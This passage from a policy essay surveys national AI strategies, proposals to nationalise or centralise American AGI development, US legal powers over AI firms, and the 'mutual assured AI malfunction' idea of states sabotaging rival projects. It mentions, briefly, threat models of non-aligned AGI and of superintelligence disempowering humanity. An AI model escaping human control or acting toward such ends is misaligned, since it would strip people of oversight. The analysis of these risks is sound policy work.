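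The State Council also listed risks, including lost jobs, violations of privacy and trouble in international relations. It wanted AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it wanted China to be able to assess the security of AI systems by 2025. The risks it named did not include loss of control to a superintelligence. Chinese leaders began to discuss AGI by name in 2023.

The industry ministry followed with its own three-year plan in December 2017, which DigiChina also translated. According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The State Council wanted companies to choose the technology and the government to provide planning, support and regulation.

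Writers often credit AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, with prompting the plan. AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

AlphaGo may have raised the priority of China's 2017 AI plan or won it a larger audience, but it did not start Chinese planning for AI. China already had a three-year AI plan in May 2016. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016) presents that plan as a way to carry out a State Council guideline from 2015, before either AlphaGo match. Officials completed the 2017 plan on 8 July, about six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, which is very little time to draft a document of that length and get ministries to agree on it. The State Council justified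 the plan instead by saying that the major developed countries were already adopting their own AI strategies.

JASON's scientists concluded that AlphaGo's victories showed no breakthrough in general machine intelligence. They were probably right, but a government can respond to such a demonstration without believing that AGI is near.

### Putin's remark and Russia's budget

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China released its plan, Vladimir Putin made the most quoted statement of the period. He told an audience that the country or group that leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Read alone, the sentence is close to the dominance argument.

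Putin was speaking at an event for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on the first day of the Russian school year, with more than a million pupils expected to watch online. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are mostly advice on choosing a career. He named space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields but did not mention AI in these remarks, and the famous sentence came from another part of the event.

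AAP's *Putin* (2017), a news agency report, adds that Putin called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable". He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender. GantNews reports him saying that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. This promise was easy to make, because Russia was nowhere near the lead. Wilson Quarterly (2018) cites an estimate that the Russian market for AI and machine learning was worth less than $12 million in 2017. Nocetti (2020), of the French institute IFRI, treats the remark as hyperbole and describes Russia as an outsider in AI.

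The remark had more effect abroad. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits it with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

Russia adopted a national strategy two years later, by a presidential decree of 10 October 2019. The text, in CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), gives AGI more prominence than the Chinese plan does. It defines AGI as AI that can solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person can. It makes creating AGI an aim of basic research, but warns that creating it could have negative consequences through social and technological change. Yet the strategy's main argument is economic: a few leading companies were trying to secure control of the world market, and Russia would fall behind unless it developed its own technology.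 The strategy does not predict that AI will bring military dominance.

Early in 2020, Russian officials planned to spend 125 billion rubles (about $1.7 billion) on the federal AI project through 2024, but by August they had cut the plan to 27.7 billion, according to CNA (2020), an American research organisation. The economy ministry described this as a change in its approach to budgeting and called the remaining federal funds the "central part", according to ICT.Moscow's *Developers of “Artificial Intelligence” federal project reduced its budget* (2020). Realnoe Vremya reported in *Vyacheslav Fedulov* that when the project started, the ministry intended to spend 31.5 billion rubles, about a quarter of the original figure.

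The Russian government's AI budget did not match what Putin had told the schoolchildren. In the *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), also translated by CSET, a Russian think tank reported that the country's AI industry was lagging and recommended three to five times as much research funding. In December 2025 a state-linked office in Moscow put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

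### The Pentagon and the National Security Commission

The US Defense Department completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and released an unclassified summary in February 2019. The summary defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns and making predictions. It did not discuss AGI. The department warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, and that American forces would lose their advantages if they were slow to adopt it. Its examples of military uses included predicting equipment failures and helping commanders understand a battlefield.

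The Department of Defense created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, before publishing its AI strategy, to spread AI through the armed forces. For 2020, it asked Congress for about $927 million for AI and machine learning. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2020), a RAND assessment, found that the department had not given the centre enough authority or resources to do its job. It also found that methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough for systems on which lives depend, three years after JASON had raised the same problem.

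In 2020 a House of Representatives task force on defence called for AI work on the scale of a "Manhattan Project", according to GovernmentCIO Media. Its proposals were much smaller. The Pentagon would reform its purchasing rules and consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative in every major weapons programme. The task force wanted the United States to remain competitive with China and Russia in existing kinds of AI, and did not have in mind a single machine that would end the competition.

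In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who had promoted the Third Offset, was vice-chair. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and annual federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026.

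The commission's recommendations had almost nothing to do with AGI, but one of its aims resembles the last premise of the dominance argument, that the loser cannot catch up. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly through export controls on the machines that make them. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Others had also called for such controls, so the commission's influence on the decision is hard to separate from theirs. A government could therefore try to hold a rival back because it feared ordinary military and economic competition, without believing in superintelligence.

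The commissioners also wanted the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They were thinking of a system that is unreliable or badly used, not one that resists its operators. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy was far more urgent about adopting AI.

### Britain names a threat from the machine

The British government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021. Most of it was about growth. Ministers wanted Britain to be a global AI superpower within ten years, and said the government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014.

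But the British strategy also committed the government to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". A non-aligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Russian strategy had warned only of disruption that might accompany AGI, whereas the British one identified the AI itself as a possible source of danger. It acknowledged that AGI might sound like science fiction, but noted that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field.

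The strategy proposed a modest response to this warning. Officials were to work with defence, national security and leading researchers to understand how the state could advance AI safely and reduce catastrophic risks, but the strategy created no new body to do this. In April 2023, nineteen months later and after the release of ChatGPT, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which they turned into an AI Safety Institute that November. The strategy shows that people in government already understood the concern in 2021, which may have helped them act quickly in 2023, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT did more to prompt the funding.

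### How far strategies create the futures they describe

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments made much the same argument: AI is inevitable and will disrupt everything, other countries are already competing, and the government must therefore lead. The governments differed in the national futures they imagined. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the strategies help to bring these futures about, because governments then put money and institutions behind them. They call this "performative politics", a phrase Tran adopts in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control of AI.

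Governments also gave each other reasons to compete, whether or not they believed in AGI. The State Council justified China's plan partly by pointing to foreign strategies, and American officials then cited Chinese and Russian ambitions to justify their own plans.

The finding has clear limits as evidence about policy, because a comparison of documents can show how governments described AI but not what they would have done without the documents. Chinese companies were investing before the State Council wrote its plan, so their later success is weak evidence of the plan's effect. Russia is harder to explain with the theory, because its government announced ambitious plans, including research on AGI, and then cut the planned budget by more than three-quarters.

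Tran adds that ethical language in a strategy does not prove that the people affected can influence decisions. Similarly, Britain's sentence on AGI recorded a concern but gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous project.

AGI itself fits the theory poorly. Most governments left it out of their plans, while OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build it with private money. The companies believed the prediction more strongly than governments did, and by 2021 they were also doing much of the work that would test it.

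## Proposals for a government AGI project and for nationalising AI companies

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He said this was mainly a forecast. He wrote that officials would not let a start-up build the country's most important weapon, whether or not people in San Francisco liked the idea of a government project.

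### Why Aschenbrenner expected the state to take over

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to respond to AI as it had to Covid-19, ignoring it until something frightened officials and then acting quickly and on a large scale. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He thought the trigger might be an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure or helped a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American AI laboratory.

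He also argued that companies could not do the job. No private firm could protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence effort without the government's help. Competition would push laboratories to rush through the most dangerous stage, and regulators would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them.

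Aschenbrenner did not expect literal nationalisation, though he did not rule it out. He imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for the chips and power, and the Senate might confirm the project's leaders. The state would control the project more than own it. He noted that more would also stay in private hands than in the nuclear programme, where companies make parts for weapons but may never possess a finished one.

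*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states usually buy the technologies their armies depend on rather than take them over. Every tank and missile relies on electricity, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for it, or for steel, computing or the internet. On this view, large-scale nationalisation is costly, and a state can keep its secrets and its lead without it.

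The examples are good, but they are all technologies that became powerful gradually and in many places at once. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would arrive suddenly, with only two or three developers in the lead, which would make it more like the atomic bomb. This is the same disagreement about the speed of progress that the whole dominance argument depends on. As of October 2026, his deadline had not passed, the leading laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for them.

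### The Commission's recommendation

An official body proposed a similar project five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Congress had created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners asked Congress for two specific measures:

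- broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with money to match;
- an instruction to the defence secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for defence orders.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second requirement is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so the definition sets two different thresholds, and Congress could not have used it to tell when the project had succeeded.

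All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo projects had with industry, but that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

The evidence for the recommendation should be in the report's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. It opens with a general claim that whoever leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. It then describes a country trying to catch up. By the Commission's account:

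- the United States led in most of the building blocks of AI, including advanced chips, computing power and models;
- Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips;
- the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones in AI;
- Chinese censors required companies to test their models on tens of thousands of questions, which might hold the models back.

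The chapter gives some reasons for concern. China planned to raise its total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, and the Commission noted that military AI probably needs only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that the commercial market needs. A chip shortage might therefore slow Chinese companies more than the Chinese army. But these facts concern industry and existing military uses of AI, and the Commission described no Chinese project to build AGI.

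One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI as a powerful tool, not to reach AGI (Chan, 2026). Outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme, but anyone who wants to spend public money on a race should provide some evidence that one exists.

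Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later advised the White House, made the most detailed criticism that week in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. As far as he could tell, the terms AGI and Manhattan Project appeared nowhere in the almost 800-page report outside this recommendation, and he suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted it to test the public's reaction. He noted that the commissioners had not said who would lead the project, whether the companies would merge, which company's technical approach it would use, or whether the many foreign researchers at American laboratories could take part. Ball also doubted that ever-larger models would bring large gains. The progress that METR has measured since then weakens this objection but doesn't answer his questions about how the project would run.

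Kuiken's defence was that the United States should always expect to be surprised by China, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. Two months after the recommendation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans. The argument is a reasonable case for better intelligence and for keeping a lead, but not for a crash programme, because it would justify one in any technology, whatever the rival was doing. In the late 1950s, American officials exaggerated a Soviet lead in missiles, and that belief helped to justify a large build-up.

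Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, though he conceded that there were risks along the way. His answer addressed which country should have AGI rather than whether people could control it.

Aschenbrenner's essays had made the idea familiar in Washington, and they may well have influenced the Commission. Congress has not set up the programme.

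### What American law allows

A government can gain control over AI companies by degrees, and the mildest form is voluntary cooperation. In 2026, for example, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Quartz, asked companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Stronger control requires money, a contract or a legal power.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | Source of the power | Main limit |
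|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Models and services | Money from Congress | Companies can refuse |
| Security requirements | Vetted staff and secure sites | Terms of classified contracts, export controls | Weak outside government work |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue | Defense Production Act | The government must pay, and some orders are refusable |
| Equity stakes | Shares, perhaps votes and board seats | Owners' consent or a new law | Constitutional limits on taxes and takings |
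| Seizure | Possession of the business | An act of Congress | Fair compensation |

Federal agencies normally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so the Commission asked for multiyear contracting authority. A company that will spend several years building a data centre wants assurance that its customer will still be paying when the work is finished.

Contracts are also the easiest way to impose security. A firm that wants classified work must accept government vetting of its staff and inspection of its premises. Export-control law reaches further, because it can stop a company from sending a controlled technology abroad or, in many cases, from sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. But the executive branch has no general power to make a commercial laboratory vet its employees or move them to a guarded site. The nearest precedent, the "born secret"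 rule in the Atomic Energy Act, covers only nuclear information.

**Priority orders.** Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before its other orders. Orders rated DX go ahead of all others, including defence orders with the lower DO rating. Ball explained that a DX rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells and for the electrical transformers data centres need. He thought this came close to a command economy for AI, although it would not let the government seize anything.

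The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the president might use this power to create a monopoly without the government having to own any companies. If the government took up enough of the country's computing power, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model.

Congress limited this power. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he cannot meet defence needs otherwise without serious disruption. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not normally supply, or that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research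 might therefore have grounds to withhold it. The officials who wrote these rules had physical goods in mind, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to a model.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act only lightly on AI. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report on their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026.

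**Equity stakes.** The government can buy shares from a willing seller if it has money it may lawfully use for that purpose. The Trump administration has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, and *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) compares those earlier deals with a new proposal for AI. The government paid for its stake of about 10% in Intel, taken in August 2025, largely with grants it had already awarded. AI companies that receive no such grants have less reason to agree. Taking shares from unwilling owners would require a new law, which the owners would probably challenge as a seizure of property without compensation or as a kind of tax that the Constitution restricts.

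The main precedent on seizing a company dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had exceeded his powers. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had decided against giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. In an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

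The ruling leaves Congress free to authorise a seizure. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a 1916 law, and their owners got them back in 1920. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. Narrower laws remain, including one that allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a mandatory order for the armed forces. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for anything it takes.

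Aschenbrenner wrote that if a laboratory built superintelligence tomorrow, the federal government would of course step in. Under *Youngstown*, it would generally need a law to do so without the company's consent. But that ruling might protect an AI company less than it protected the steelmakers. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and the steelmakers got their mills back. In 55 days, officials holding a laboratory could copy its models, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy.

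### The case for and against a single project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, accepts much of Aschenbrenner's diagnosis. Gladstone thought Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory and that the stakes were too high to leave things as they were. But after a year of studying how a national project might work, it warned that setting one up and securing it would not be easy.

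State ownership does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union even though the project's sites were guarded. A single AI project would leave spies fewer sites to target, but a spy who got in would find the combined work of every laboratory. The need for better security is therefore a reason for guards, vetting and counter-intelligence, which the government could provide to several companies without merging them.

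Merging the companies might reduce the pressure to cut corners. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to use part of its lead to work on safety, and competing companies would find it hard to agree on a pause. A national project could pause by itself if it was far enough ahead of China. But announcing one might shrink that lead. Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who argued in 2024 that China had not yet made a centralised effort and that an American one would give it a reason to. Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and pool its best chips there whenever its government decided to, though those details are now dated.

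*Against Aschenbrenner* takes this further, drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears. He found that twentieth-century governments failed to deal with threats they recognised to humanity's survival when they came to see them as matters of national defence instead of dangers to everyone. The failed talks on atomic energy in 1946 fit this pattern, and they also show how hard it is to avoid, since Stalin had started his own programme before they began. An American project would probably speed up a race, but a race could still happen without one.

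In response to the fear of concentrated power, Aschenbrenner argues that democracies already live with this danger. The American army could already seize the country, but laws, courts and customs prevent it, including the refusal of generals to follow illegal orders. He thinks these safeguards have proved themselves over centuries, while the special boards meant to govern AI laboratories failed the first time they were tested.

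His argument about the laboratories is persuasive, but his confidence in the state is harder to reconcile with his own warning about chief executives. He thinks an executive could stage a coup because AI would have replaced the employees who might have refused to help. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order from a president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned of this danger. Under a national project, a government would need new safeguards, such as systems that several branches must jointly authorise, before the existing ones could work.

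Matt Chessen and Craig Martell have argued that the Apollo programme would be a better model than the Manhattan Project. Kuiken grouped the two together because both relied on contractors, but Apollo was a civilian programme with a public goal and a budget that Congress debated every year, whereas most members of Congress did not know that the Manhattan Project existed. Aschenbrenner himself thought that this secrecy from Congress should not be repeated.

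An open programme would make abuse of power harder to hide and might alarm China less. It would also reveal more about the American work, which is a serious drawback if that work produces a decisive weapon.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's recommendation, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It put the Department of Energy in charge, which inherited the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's successor.

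The resemblance does not go much further. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Trump gave officials 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The stated goal was to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

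None of these goals is AGI. The Commission wanted the government to pay companies to win a race to AGI, and to give them a DX rating, which would give them priority for supplies. Genesis gives no company that rating and leaves frontier models to the private sector. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia signed agreements to take part, and they remained free to pursue AGI independently.

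The order came with no funding of its own. In December 2025 the department announced an initial sum of about $320 million for the work, about one three-thousandth of the cost of the trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner expected his project to need.

The designers of Genesis clearly believed that AI would matter a great deal to science and to competition with other countries. But there is little sign that they acted on the prediction that it would give a decisive military advantage. If the government had believed this prediction, it would probably not have built a platform for materials science and left private companies to develop the AI that would provide the advantage.

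### The argument over ownership in 2026

Nationalisation became an issue in Congress in summer 2026, for reasons that had little to do with China. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he later introduced. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, a public fund would hold shares worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per American.

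If half of the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion, so the bill must cover the big technology companies as well as specialised laboratories such as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the public would also gain voting rights and seats on company boards. The bill would therefore partly nationalise the companies, not merely tax them. Sanders saw the companies as the source of danger, and he wanted to share the wealth from AI and take decisions about it away from what he called "Big Tech oligarchs".

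Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pitched some form of public participation to Trump, and Anthropic had also suggested it. Trump spoke of a possible "partnership with the American public". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use any shares for children's savings accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. These versions would spread the profits, a much smaller step than giving the government control.

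David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, attacked the proposal on 5 June. "Nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward", he wrote. But he blamed the proposal's popularity on the laboratories, whose chief executives had repeatedly told the public to expect massive job losses. He said he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax", in remarks quoted by Gizmodo (2026). Sacks had a point, because companies had used dramatic forecasts about AI to explain why their work mattered, and voters who believed those forecasts had good reason to ask why a few private owners should keep the proceeds.

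Three days later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a general case against state control, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. This is a useful warning about weak arguments that keep coming back, but it cannot show that they are wrong about AI. Congress put atomic technology under state ownership in 1946, and few people now want private companies to own atomic bombs.

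On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further than Sanders and argued for expropriating the companies. The Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle to taking them without compensation, and compensating the owners in full would cost the public trillions of dollars. Sanders's tax is an attempt to avoid this choice, so its legal status would matter a great deal.

Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, disliked the prospect of nationalisation but predicted that AI companies would be fully nationalised within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He said he had spent six months warning AI executives about it.

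Senators were much less keen than Karp's prediction would suggest. Ron Johnson, a Republican, did not want the government involved in the private sector, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, said the plan sounded "communist". Others gave more specific reasons to Chalfant (2026), in *Government stakes in AI*:

- Mike Rounds, a Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one company and then find that another had a better product.
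- Tim Kaine, a Democrat, thought rival bidders would expect the Pentagon to favour any company in which it held shares.
- Angus King, an independent, saw a conflict of interest if the government had to regulate a company whose profits it shared.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to break up the big technology companies, not own them, although he was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund.

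Rounds's objection hardly applies to Sanders's bill, which would take the same share of every large AI company, but King's applies fully. A government that relied on AI dividends to send every citizen a cheque would lose money by stopping a dangerous model, and voters would notice the smaller cheques before they noticed the danger.

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and companies would have to pause their most advanced development until the rules were in place. After that, they would need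 federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

This time the main danger was the AI itself, and Sanders asked whether people wanted to develop something that could act independently of human control. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support shows that some people inside the companies shared this fear, but there were too few endorsements to tell how common it was.

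Unless Congress also passed the June bill, the September bill would leave the companies in private hands and avoid King's conflict of interest. The definition of superintelligence would need to be more precise, since existing models already exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and a court would have to decide how many tasks were enough to qualify. Neither bill had become law by early October 2026. Republicans controlled Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree on far milder rules.

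## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would bind American companies, but it could not stop a foreign project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected governments to deal with such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

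Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI. Like Schmidt's commission, they wanted the United States to stay competitive and to keep advanced chips from those who might misuse them. But they argued that no major power would let another get decisively ahead in AI.

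### How the threat is meant to work

The argument starts from the premise that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage. A promise to use it peacefully would not reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. If the leading country lost control of its system, the AI would threaten everyone, including that country's allies. Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they thought its builders could control it.

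Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival's project is complete. Their options escalate from covert interference with a model's training, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, notes that starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

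States might do all this without any agreement, and the authors think that such an unplanned contest would be very dangerous. To make it more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments:

- set out the steps they would take as a rival's project became more threatening;
- discuss which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage, and keep revising the answer;
- tie their threats to concrete national security interests;
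- avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation;
- accept inspections and other ways of verifying what each side is doing.

Aschenbrenner had also foreseen sabotage. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposed offering China a deal once it was clear the United States would win, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. His timing is a problem because China would have the strongest reason for sabotage when it became sure of losing.

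### When sabotage pays

A government considering sabotage has to weigh the loss it might prevent against the war it might start. In a simple model, sabotage is worthwhile if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *e* × *W*

where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *p* is the chance that the rival's project yields a decisive strategic advantage, and *L* is the loss that this would cause. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the sabotage, *e* is the chance that it leads to war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

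Suppose, purely for illustration, that *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100, *c* = 1, *e* = 0.05 and *W* = 150. The expected cost of sabotage is 1 + 0.05 × 150 = 8.5. If the government puts *p* at 0.2, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 10, so it is worthwhile. If the government puts *p* at 0.1, sabotage prevents an expected loss of only 5, so the government does better to leave the project alone.

Belief in a prediction of transformative AI can lead a government to attack a rival's project that it would otherwise have left alone. A government that doubts the prediction could also ignore a project that really would give its rival a decisive advantage.

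Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, treats belief as the first of three conditions. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, takes the case of China threatening an American project, and gives his own odds:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. Given that belief, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
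3. Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a forecast. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show where the forecast could fail. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so American success might take China by surprise. He also suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should try to make China more worried about superintelligence. In the model, that means raising *p*, which makes the threat more believable and an actual attack more likely.

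Small changes in the other numbers move the point at which sabotage begins to pay.

| Case | Change from the first example | Sabotage pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| First example | None | 0.17 |
| Computing is more dispersed | *s* falls to 0.25 | 0.34 |
| War is twice as likely | *e* rises to 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Sabotage only delays the project | It prevents half of *L* | 0.34 |
| Covert, cheap and unreliable sabotage | *s* = 0.1, *c* = 0.1, *e* = 0.002 | 0.04 |

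Covert sabotage can make sense even to a government that thinks the prediction is probably wrong. The model leaves out other options, though, such as catching up or stealing the finished system. China might reasonably count on one of these. Russia has less hope of competing, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack.

A threat that is worth carrying out may still fail to deter. Suppose the rival also puts *p* at 0.2, values the advantage at 100 and expects an attack. Its project survives half the time, so its expected gain is 10, and the risk of war reduces that to 2.5. Unless the project costs more than 2.5, the rival builds and the other side attacks. Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a third colleague at RAND made a related objection in 2025, that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well carry on and hope the project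 survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can change how a country builds AI even if the country refuses to stop. If rivals threaten to sabotage only the riskiest methods, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. This is plausible when the safer method is nearly as fast, but a country that expects the winner to take everything will not give up much speed. In the United States, private companies make most of these decisions. A foreign threat would have to frighten the US government into restraining them, and the government's legal power to do so is limited, as the last section showed.

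### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD depends on retaliation, but under MAIM states attack before the dangerous system exists, much as some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s before it had the bomb. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because a first strike was hopeless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They say the comparison was meant only to explain the idea, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. They hope only that MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a verifiable system of deterrence.

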